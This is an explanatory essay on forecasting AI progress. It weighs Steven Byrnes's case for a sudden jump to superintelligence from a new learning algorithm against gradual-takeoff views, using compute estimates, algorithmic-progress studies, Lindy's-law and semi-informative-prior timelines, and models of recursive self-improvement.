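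## Could a new learning algorithm overtake language models suddenly?

Steven Byrnes, of the Astera Institute, expects a different learning algorithm to replace LLMs. Testing whether LLMs are getting better at learning would matter less if he is right. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that the new algorithm could go from an obscure research topic to superintelligence within two years, and possibly much faster. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

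### From the cortex to superintelligence

Byrnes notes that groups of people can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without help. He thinks no current AI can do that without people repeatedly stepping in, and that LLMs never will, whatever training or tools developers add. But some algorithm can do it, because human brains do.

He also thinks this algorithm must be fairly compact. People have about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Human brains have had little time to evolve since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish)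 core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and LLMs lack.

He thinks a human-level system would need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run it at human speed, and could even train it. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for the LLMs of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so this would be about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Ten chips each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would take about 23 days, which roughly matches his estimate.

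Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research to remain once the new method starts to look important. LLMs become useful early by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation stops helping near the limits of human knowledge. The new algorithm would instead learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess, and would attract little attention while LLMs were still better at everything. By the time it could do important things that LLMs could not, most of the research would already be done, and its developers could then make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

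A single training run might take the system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. Byrnes's argument does not depend on AI systems improving themselves, although he thinks this could speed up progress further.

He does not defend every step in the essay:

| Claim | Support he gives in the essay |
|---|---|
| LLMs will never become superintelligent | States this as his belief and declines to argue for it |
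| A compact, general learning algorithm exists | Argues from the cortex, the genome and the short time since chimpanzees |
| One gaming card would be enough | Calls this a guess and refers readers to his other writing |
| 0 to 30 person-years of work would remain | Argues from the compact core, AlphaZero and the lack of an obvious bottleneck |
| The change would take two years at most | Infers this from the low compute and the small amount of remaining work |

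His conclusion depends on the undefended claims. If he is wrong about LLMs, they could reach superintelligence before another algorithm matters. If he is wrong about compute, the new method would need large clusters, and progress could depend on how quickly companies expanded them.

In early 2026, Byrnes gave some of his reasons for doubting LLMs on the podcast *Doom Debates*. He no longer says that LLMs will plateau, since they may keep improving at many things, as chess engines do. He also admitted that he would probably have underestimated them if forced to guess in advance. But he thinks an LLM can only build so far on a new idea that is in its context but not in its weights. He doubts that millions of LLMs in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years would develop new science the way people did.

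This is largely the problem of continual learning. Byrnes doubts that LLMs can solve it, but if researchers found a way to update an LLM's weights indefinitely with sound new knowledge, they would have added the missing component to LLMs rather than replaced them.

### How much the brain can prove

The brain shows that a physical system can learn this generally, but not that the learning depends on one idea. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that the genome has room for, say, twenty separate innovations. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation was probably useful when it appeared. Researchers who found a few of them might therefore get a useful but limited system, then need years to find the rest.

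Another commenter answered with an analogy to the steam engine. Inventors developed it gradually from simpler machines, but someone copying a modern engine part by part might have nothing that worked until the last part was in place. The same could happen to researchers copying the brain, depending on the order they found the parts in. Byrnes himself replied that a partial copy might work, but only at things existing AI can already do.

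It is also unclear which part of the brain LLMs lack. A third commenter thought the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same thing, which is to build a predictive model of the world. On that view, LLMs lack counterparts to other brain regions, and AGI would be an LLM with several additions. The example of the brain is compatible with both that kind of hybrid and Byrnes's replacement for LLMs.

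Byrnes's estimate of training compute looks low even compared with the brain. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) puts the brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Over 30 years, or roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, that is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 50 times Byrnes's figure. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for a human lifetime, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, is 15 times Byrnes's figure. Byrnes can be right only if these estimates overstate what the brain does or the new algorithm learns more efficiently than the brain.

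Many research groups could afford the compute in even the higher estimates. A commenter estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Experiments on this scale became this cheap only recently, so for most of the decades spent looking for the algorithm, few researchers could have tested a candidate with this much compute. Their failure to find it is therefore weaker evidence against it than it seems.

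### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects more warning. People usually build a poor version of a valuable technology before a good one, and they start using the poor version if it is profitable. Advantages such as speed, scale and ease of copying can also make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level. An AI that reasoned worse than a person could still be worth using if it worked a hundred times as fast. Christiano therefore expects AI to transform the economy visibly before superintelligence arrives. In his best-known formulation, world output will double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year.

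Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated this in 2021. Yudkowsky, who has long expected a sudden takeoff, accepted that precursors exist but doubted that they would be useful enough to make progress smooth. For example, the builders of the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, had a nearly self-sustaining pile an hour before it became self-sustaining, but earlier nuclear systems had produced little net power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were gliders, not slower powered aeroplanes.

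The two sides disagree about how much economic impact AI will have before takeoff. In *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, Christiano expects that impact to grow so much that automating the whole economy will look like a natural extension of the trend. He takes the fast view to predict a smaller impact, somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion. That range is so wide that most outcomes would fit it. In April 2025, Erdil estimated that the AI industry's revenue was probably tens of billions of dollars a year, which rules out the bottom of the range but is still consistent with the fast view.

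In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Greenblatt treats the enormous investment in AI as evidence favoring Christiano's view over the sudden view by about 2 to 1. Someone who had given the sudden view a 50% chance should then lower it to 33%, and someone at 90% should lower it to 82%. But Byrnes can answer that this money has gone into LLMs. He expects the new kind of AI to become superintelligent before anyone deploys it widely, so it might earn almost nothing before then.

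Greenblatt's main objection applies to any new method. He expects an early version to be far less efficient than the final one, and its developers to compensate by using a large cluster and perhaps by combining it with LLMs. He therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research, on much more hardware, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A method with a compact core might also still take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but developing LLMs took many years.

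Greenblatt expects the transition to take six months to a few years, or possibly a decade. That range includes Byrnes's upper limit of two years, so they disagree mainly about how much hardware and work the transition would require. Greenblatt gives only about a 3% chance that a small team, using the equivalent of fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gives about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. A forecaster can therefore reject Byrnes's fastest scenario and still think a sudden jump is possible.

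### What Go suggests about passing human level

AlphaZero supports Byrnes less clearly than he suggests. Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute improved the play of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related system for Go, by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability. He concluded that going from skilled play (2 standard deviations above the human median) to strongly superhuman play (7.5 above) would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute.

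Go may also be easier to improve at than most intellectual work. Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, takes up what further scaling would bring once AI matches top human experts. Near that level, he expects closer to 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. The same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would then take far longer if developers had to wait for larger training runs:

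| Gain per tenfold compute | Extra compute for the climb | Time if the largest runs grow fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 2.3 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 4.6 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 7.6 years |

These times assume that the system reaches skilled-human level only by using the largest clusters available. If it reached that level on ten chips, companies would already have the extra compute in their data centres. Developers could then make the remaining improvements as fast as they could rewrite the software and run the training. Byrnes expects this because he thinks the new algorithm will need very little compute.

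### How often technologies jump

The history of technology is evidence against a sudden change, but it does not rule one out. Even among trends that AI Impacts chose as likely to contain jumps, only about a third had a large, robust jump at any point in their recorded history, so the chance of one in any given year is much lower.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom make sudden advances that could have come years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, a baseball bat that became popular in 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases and baseball bats are weak comparisons because few people were working hard to improve them. The nuclear chain reaction is a closer comparison because it depended on advances in physics. If AGI depends on an equally deep insight into learning, spending on LLMs might not make it arrive much sooner.

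Some problems also resist great effort and then turn out to have short solutions. Byrnes mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics with a $1 million prize. Nobody can infer how complicated a proof would be from how long the problem has gone unsolved. The same is true of the missing algorithm, although the comparison doesn't show that a short solution exists.

The superconductor of 1987 may be the most relevant of AI Impacts' cases, because it came from a new kind of material rather than steady refinement of the old ones. But it is only a partial precedent. The jump was in a single property, the temperature at which the material worked, while Byrnes expects one discovery to improve nearly every intellectual skill at once.

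### What made language models more efficient

LLMs replaced an older design. Before the transformer, many language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one piece at a time and carry a running summary forward. A 2020 study of scaling plotted error against the number of weights for both designs and found different curves. Byrnes cites this as evidence that a new method can have a different relationship between compute and performance, although the number of weights is only a rough guide to compute. If Byrnes is right, forecasts based on the transformer's curve would not help predict the performance of its successor.

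But newer alternatives have not repeated the transformer's success. One commenter on Byrnes's essay listed RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based, which all roughly match transformers but don't clearly surpass them. The commenter inferred that these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scaling. Another replied that the bottleneck might lie in the general approach, since all of them are neural networks trained in similar ways. This suggests that changing the architecture alone may bring little improvement, but it is weaker evidence about the new kind of learning that Byrnes has in mind.

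It is hard to estimate how much algorithmic improvements have contributed to AI progress. An earlier study estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations responsible. They trained small models with and without important innovations from the period and could explain less than a tenfold gain. From other research, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Together these gains come to less than 100-fold, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

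MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the paper, attributes most of the gains to innovations that save more compute as training runs grow. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one is

advantage = C<sup>0.25</sup>

where C is the size of the training run compared with a small experiment in which the methods perform equally. In a run 10,000 times as large, the new method needs a tenth of the compute. In a run 100 million times as large, it needs a hundredth. The numbers are invented, but they show how a method could look ordinary in a small laboratory and be far ahead in a large data centre.

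Scale also affects the measured rate of progress. If everyone adopted this method and nobody improved it, its advantage over the old one would still grow as training runs became larger. A calculation that compared new models with the old method would count that growth as continuing algorithmic progress, although it came from spending more on compute.

### Whether researchers soon reach the ceiling

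In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) uses these results as evidence for a sudden takeoff. He argues that the transformer brought a very large gain and that later changes to the core learning algorithm brought perhaps a tenfold gain between 2018 and early 2026. If researchers generally approach the limit of a method this quickly, a new method would not need thousands of person-years of refinement.

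He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, almost 600 times less. Byrnes suggests one possible breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better suited to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
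| All four together | 600 |

Byrnes chose the factors as a plausible illustration and did not measure them. They multiply to the right total, but other combinations would too. He also calls the comparison weak evidence about a future method and says he has no experience training LLMs.

Commenters thought he had underestimated the improvements. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the study had not tested, including a training method called Muon that the commenter said gave about a twofold improvement. Another thought the experiments were too small to detect some benefits. One of the study's authors replied that the study covered only the period up to the first half of 2023, which left out Muon and many other recent advances. It also left out reinforcement learning, one of the largest changes since then.

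What people call algorithmic progress also includes better data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The team behind the earlier study, quoted by MIT CSAIL, acknowledges that its method does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Even with a tenfold limit on changes to the core algorithm, LLMs' capabilities could therefore grow much faster.

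Byrnes thinks data would matter little for the new algorithm he expects, because it would not depend on imitation. He also thinks its low compute needs would make experiments faster. If he is right on both points, developers might refine it more quickly than they refined LLMs. But we cannot confirm either point from the history of LLMs.

### Do important ideas work only at large scale?

Erdil argues the opposite about software. He thinks most important innovations require a lot of compute to discover and work only at large scale. If so, a small group with a few chips would probably miss the next major algorithm or have no way to see its value.

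Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support this. Most of the innovations they tested brought small gains that did not depend on scale, so Erdil's statement is too broad if it refers to the number of innovations. It is much closer to the truth if it refers to the size of their contribution, because scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gains. Even the transformer, however, was already much better than an LSTM at the scale of 2018, and it became more valuable at larger scales.

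DeepSeek-V3 is a more recent case. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations worked best at large scale. DeepSeek had far less compute than its American rivals but still much more than a few gaming cards, so this case fits Erdil's view better than Byrnes's.

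These findings make it less likely that a small team could develop superintelligence alone, but they do not make a jump unlikely. A company could take a method that performed modestly in small tests, run it on a large cluster, and find that the method's advantage had grown a hundredfold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly concludes that scale-dependent algorithms can support arguments for or against rapid AI improvement through software alone, depending on the rest of the forecaster's model.

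Byrnes can also reject the comparison, since LLM research may be a poor guide to an algorithm that learns differently. But the brain is not evidence that such an algorithm would work at small scale. By Erdil's figure, a person's brain has performed 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of 30, a twentieth of what GPT-4's training used. A brain-like algorithm that needed most of those operations before it did anything impressive would be hard to recognise in a small experiment.

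### From a large cluster to a gaming card

Greenblatt's warning period depends on the rate of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute later developers need to reproduce a capability falls. Estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calculates a 16-fold or 60-fold reduction a year, depending on how it combines the trends. Its overall forecast for the next year is a reduction of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

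A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that its high estimate came mostly from two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. These models used so much compute that later developers could easily match them with much less. Without them, the result would probably be close to earlier estimates. But a new paradigm might start out equally wasteful, in which case the high estimate would be the relevant one.

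Suppose someone first achieves superintelligence with a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Reaching Byrnes's 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> would require a 50,000-fold reduction. That takes about 16 years if the compute needed halves each year, 3.6 years if it falls 20-fold a year, and two years if it falls 200-fold a year. On this calculation, superintelligence would run on a large cluster well before it could run on a gaming card, as Greenblatt expects. But the first version could still arrive suddenly, so a long gap would not guarantee a gradual transition.

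### Where a new paradigm would start

Scott Alexander expects a paradigm shift to leave the overall trend mostly unchanged. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue after extra compute stopped improving the old ones. He thinks the leading companies will not risk switching while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he expects the companies to spend a few months trying alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and then scaling to resume. He concludes that a new paradigm will most likely start at the level of capability where LLMs stop, and that it will improve at the same rate.

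Investors have already put large sums into alternatives to LLMs, including Yann LeCun's and David Silver's companies. A new method may therefore be well developed by the time LLMs stall, which would make a sudden jump less likely. But most compute still goes into LLMs, and it would be available for a better method, so a sudden jump is still possible.

Alexander himself points out that a company that found a new paradigm in 2030 would already have the data centres. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, so such a company could skip much of the wait. This makes his forecast of an unchanged rate less secure, because an efficient new method could use those data centres to jump ahead.

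Whether that happens depends on how much compute the new method needs to match the best LLM. If it needs as much as the LLM did, it starts level and has to wait for larger clusters, as Alexander expects. If it needs a thousandth as much, its developers can immediately give it a thousand times more compute than it needs to draw level. The table converts that spare compute into years, assuming that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year:

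| Compute the new method needs to match the best LLM | Spare compute available | Years of growth in compute available at once |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the LLM | None | 0 |
| One tenth | 10 times | 1.7 |
| One hundredth | 100 times | 3.3 |
| One thousandth | 1,000 times | 5.0 |
| One 50,000th | 50,000 times | 7.8 |

The last row corresponds to Byrnes's figure if the best LLM uses 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The years in the table count only growth in compute, and total progress is faster because algorithms also improve. Greenblatt equates two years of overall AI progress with about a 400-fold increase in effective compute, or 20-fold a year. At that rate, the spare compute in the last row equals 3.6 years of progress. That would still be a large jump, and it would be larger if the new method also gained more than LLMs from each further increase in compute.

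Byrnes and Alexander could therefore agree that LLMs will stall and that companies will quickly replace them with a new algorithm, and still expect very different results. Alexander's forecast holds only if the new algorithm needs roughly as much compute as LLMs when it replaces them, while Byrnes's holds only if it needs thousands of times less and keeps improving when given more.

Researchers could test a candidate algorithm before running it at full scale. They would train it and a transformer with several amounts of compute, perhaps 10<sup>19</sup>, 10<sup>20</sup>, 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and compare them on tasks that require learning something new. If the algorithm needed half as much compute as the transformer at every scale, the saving would equal about six months of growth in compute. If the saving instead rose from 2-fold to 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold across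 the four runs, and that pattern continued, it would reach about 500-fold at 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Complete failure in all four runs would not settle the question, because Byrnes expects the right algorithm to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete.

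## How long until the next breakthrough, and how long before it takes effect

If AGI needs a new method, a forecast has to cover both the time until somebody invents the method and the time from then until the method has a large effect on capability. The second period was about five years for the transformer and a few months for reasoning models.

### Alexander's estimate

Writing on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that AGI may need a new paradigm and asks how much time this would add. He lists the main advances that led to today's LLMs as neural networks (1950s), multi-layer networks (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024). Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong when it turned to LLMs. Alexander therefore asks how soon to expect another advance as large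 as the transformer, or deep learning itself.

His answer relies on Lindy's law, which holds that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If T years have passed since the last comparable advance, the chance of another within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, which gives 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a breakthrough this large should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years. People who expect LLMs to be enough think AGI will come at about the same time.

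The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If the next advance comes within three years, the gap will have lasted less than twelve years, so today, nine years in, is in its last quarter. A random moment has a 25% chance of falling there. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander illustrates this reasoning with a geyser. A visitor who knows only when it last erupted should expect an eruption in the next hour if that was ten minutes ago, but not if it was 100,000 years ago.

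With T = 9, the formula also gives a 10% chance that the next advance will take more than 81 years. The median wait is nine years, but the average is infinite. Alexander recommends using the law only when you know almost nothing about the subject, and he admits he doesn't know what the probability distribution it assumes would mean for AI.

### Whether today is a random moment

People don't ask about the next breakthrough at random moments. One month after OpenAI released o1, the formula gave an implausible even chance of another advance as large within a month. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out an opposite bias, which is that more people ask when AGI will arrive as it gets closer. If their number grows exponentially, half of them ask during the last doubling period before it arrives. Similarly, if the number of people asking about the next paradigm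 doubles every three years, the median wait is three years, whatever T is.

Past gaps can't show whether the formula works, because in any gap its median date is too early during the first half and too late during the second. A check across all past years would therefore find the median too early as often as too late, however long the gaps were. For example, in 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, the formula would have given an even chance of the next landmark by 1985, and in 2000, by 2033. The landmark came in 2010.

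### Which advance counts as the last one

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, an essay on using the law for predictions, asks how to define the thing whose age the forecaster counts. In Alexander's case the definition largely decides the answer:

| Last comparable advance | Chance within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Even chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 60% | 71% | 83% | 2 years |
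| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 43% | 56% | 71% | 4 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 25% | 36% | 53% | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16% | 24% | 38% | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 5% | 8% | 14% | 59 years |

Each row gives a forecast for an advance of a different size. If reasoning models count as the last advance, there is a 60% chance of another within three years, but only of one as large as reasoning models. On the estimates given earlier, o1 put the Epoch Capabilities Index 0.6 to 1.8 years ahead of trend, and faster progress followed. Another advance like that might be very valuable and still not supply whatever LLMs lack. The short wait in the top row therefore doesn't apply to an advance as large as the transformer.

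A different approach fits a constant rate to all the recent landmarks. After deep learning in 2010, Alexander's list has three more in 16 years, or one every 5.3 years. If advances arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e<sup>−3t/16</sup>

This gives a 43% chance of another breakthrough within three years, 61% within five and 85% within ten. The chance reaches 50% at 3.7 years. But the rate is estimated from only three events, so the 95% interval for the average gap runs from 1.8 to 26 years. The gaps on the list also shrink from seven years to five and then two. Advances may be coming more often, or Alexander may have included smaller advances from recent years because people still remember them.

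### If AGI needs two advances

Demis Hassabis thinks it is about as likely as not that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. If it needs two, the wait would be much longer. Lindy's formula also follows from assuming that advances come at a constant but unknown rate and that one has arrived in T years. On that assumption, the chance of two advances within t years is the square of the chance of one, so the 25% chance of one transformer-sized advance within three years becomes a 6% chance of two.

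| Method | One within 10 years | Two within 10 years | Even chance of one | Even chance of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy, from reasoning models | 83% | 69% | 2 years | 5 years |
| Constant rate since 2010 | 85% | 56% | 3.7 years | 9 years |
| Lindy, from the transformer | 53% | 28% | 9 years | 22 years |
| Lindy, from deep learning | 38% | 15% | 16 years | 39 years |

These figures apply if researchers can look for both advances at the same time. If they couldn't start looking for the second until the first was working, the lag after the first would add to the wait.

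### Hindsight, and whether the next advance is the right one

Alexander chose his landmarks knowing which ideas had led to LLMs. His list leaves out AlphaZero, which appeared in the same year as the transformer, because chatbots were not developed from it. If David Silver succeeds in building AGI from self-taught agents, a future list will probably include AlphaZero and may drop the transformer. The next breakthrough might also have already happened, in a still unrecognized paper from 2024 or 2025, in which case the only remaining delay is the time it needs to take effect.

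The formula estimates when an advance of a given size will arrive, but that advance may not be the one AGI needs. A new method could transform robotics, for example, and still leave models unable to learn a job from a few corrections. If half of all transformer-sized advances would supply the missing piece, every wait doubles, so the chance that the right one has arrived reaches 25% after six years and 50% after eighteen. If only a quarter would, it reaches those levels after twelve and thirty-six years. Nobody has a good estimate of this fraction, because the researchers who think LLMs lack something disagree about what it is.

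### Counting research effort instead of years

Lindy's law treats a year of work by a few hundred researchers the same as a year of work by many thousands. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) develops a method that can count the amount of research instead of the years. Davidson wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, rather than the date of the next paradigm. He defined AGI as programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

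The method treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 1956, when the field began, would have given the first trial a 1 in X chance. After n failed trials, the chance of success in the next m trials is

m / (X + n + m − 1)

The simplest choice, Laplace's rule of succession, sets X at 2. If each year is a trial, n is 64 by 2020 and m is 16, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Lindy's formula gives the same answer with T = 64. But setting X at 2 also means that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Davidson considered this absurd. After looking at how long other ambitious technologies had taken, he chose X = 300, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4%. This is equivalent to adding about 300 years of failure to T in Lindy's formula.

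He then redefined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI, instead of a calendar year. Davidson took 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field and estimated AI's growth at about 11%, so a year of AI research counts as about two and a half typical years. This multiplies both the past failures and the future chances, and raises the estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to train a system gives 15%. Davidson averaged the versions, set aside some probability that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

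Some of Davidson's inputs now look out of date. His lower scenario for computing had the largest training run costing $100 million in 2036, on hardware 100 times cheaper than in 2020. Scaled up from his figures for GPT-3, that run would use about 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the largest runs have grown fourfold a year since GPT-3, they passed that level around the beginning of 2026. In his framework, this means that many more trials have already failed than he assumed, but also that many more are still to come before 2036.

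Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the method ignores how close current systems are to AGI, which may be the most useful evidence available. A commenter on its LessWrong version called the method useless, because a "first trial" is not a clear event and has no sensible probability. X does drive the result, and Davidson chose it largely by judgement, but the method still shows what a very confident forecast implies. Yarrow Bouchard gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance by the end of 2032. To get that figure with yearly trials, X would have to be about 7,000, and Davidson finds anything above 3,000 hard to justify. The field's failure so far therefore can't support Bouchard's confidence, which has to come from specific evidence about AI.

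### Whether more researchers offset harder discoveries

Applying Lindy's law to the amount of research done, instead of to years, also changes Alexander's estimate. If AI research has grown 11% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, researchers will do as much work in the next 4.6 years as in the past nine. There would then be an even chance of another transformer-sized advance within 4.6 years, and a 38% chance within three.

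This assumes that a year of one person's research is as likely to produce a breakthrough now as in 2017. If researchers find the easiest ideas first, each advance will take more work than the last. If the work needed also rises 11% a year, the two effects cancel and there is again an even chance of a breakthrough within nine years. Alexander thinks this is how fields usually behave, so the time between advances stays roughly constant as the number of researchers grows. But AI has grown unusually fast, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait.

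The history of technology offers some evidence that discoveries get harder. Davidson cites research showing that the number of researchers grew exponentially through the twentieth century while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) summarises the objections. Some critics think ideas are taking fewer resources to produce, and others think the measurements are faulty. Others accept the pattern but think it reflects less disruptive technology rather than less efficient research.

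Measurements from AI are more encouraging. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses an estimate that each doubling of research effort eventually makes software about 2.4 times as efficient (1.25 doublings) in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. But the pace of progress varies widely between fields. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives efficiency doubling times of nine months for computer vision and about two years for programs that solve logic problems.

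*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that such estimates may be too high because developers' computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on more hardware. Many AI researchers would probably agree. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if any one input had been halved. They thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that less researcher effort would have had one of the smallest effects. However, the survey paper warns that some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

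All these measurements also concern steady improvement at a known task, which comes mainly from many small changes. Doubling the number of researchers may reliably produce more small improvements without doubling the chance that someone questions their shared approach and finds a new paradigm, especially if nearly all the new researchers work on LLMs.

### AI systems as researchers

AI could soon add far more research effort than new graduates do. If it doubled the rate of breakthroughs from now on, every wait in the Lindy tables would halve. Genewein and colleagues think AI has only just begun to automate AI research, although models may already be generating useful training data for their successors.

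In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how better AI speeds up AI research, which improves AI further. Suppose a 10% gain in capability speeds up research enough to bring a further 4% gain, which brings another 1.6%, and so on. The gains shrink each round and add up to about 17%. If the first 10% brought a further 11% instead, each round would be larger than the one before, and progress would keep accelerating by itself. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough for this but is getting stronger. They also list measurements they would like AI companies to make and publish.

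It would be hard to tell from outside how close a company is to the point where feedback from AI self-improvement becomes self-amplifying. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast without self-amplifying feedback. Improvements that companies share could make feedback self-amplifying across the whole field even if it isn't within any single company.

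The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds that work up. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, AI tools made most of the code changes, but output per developer did not quite double. People still had to do the rest, and research is likely to have similar bottlenecks. If half the time needed to find a new paradigm goes to ideas and half to experiments, and AI makes only the experiments ten times faster, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times faster. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for the possibility that AI gets better at narrow research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work.

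Research ideas may be harder to automate than engineering. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research paper but gave up on their most ambitious hypotheses within hours. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises the possibility that even a huge number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius. But OpenAI's models have already found proofs that specialists had missed.

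Steven Byrnes does not expect LLMs to find the new paradigm by themselves. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that they will be useful research tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch. He adds that he might not care if he were wrong, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

Byrnes's own view of the missing algorithm is another reason for doubt. AI search methods such as FunSearch need a score that registers small improvements. A program could invent thousands of learning algorithms, train each one briefly and keep the best. But if the right algorithm looks unimpressive until it is nearly complete, as Byrnes expects, the search would discard the most promising candidates. If Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt are right that weaker versions would already be useful, the same search could improve them step by step. Automated research would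 therefore shorten the wait most if the change is gradual anyway.

Byrnes guesses that the new paradigm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years" from mid-2025. He doubts it will take less than five because of the current state of the research, though he rules nothing out. His estimate is no shorter than many others, but he differs in expecting almost no lag once the method begins to look important.

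### From invention to effect

ChatGPT, which Alexander calls the transformer's first commercial success, appeared five years after the transformer. Reasoning models seem to have taken effect much faster. OpenAI announced o3 three months after it released o1, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, a month after that.

The lags differ partly because we measure them from different kinds of events. We measure the transformer's from the publication of a paper, and o1's from OpenAI's release of a working product it had developed privately. People had already been prompting GPT-3, released in 2020, to write out its steps. Measured from those early experiments, the lag for reasoning models was years rather than months.

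The rest of the difference is probably real. OpenAI could apply reinforcement learning to language models it already had, run them in existing data centres and sell them to existing customers. The transformer's developers had to build much larger models and find the computing power and data to train them. An addition to LLMs, such as a good method of continual learning, would probably spread about as quickly as o1 did. A replacement for LLMs that starts from an untrained network might have a lag closer to the transformer's, unless it can use what the industry has built since then.

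### Could seven years be enough?

Bouchard and Byrnes argued online in October 2025 about the lag between a breakthrough and its effect. Bouchard had claimed that even if researchers found the right paradigm soon, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to working AGI within seven years.

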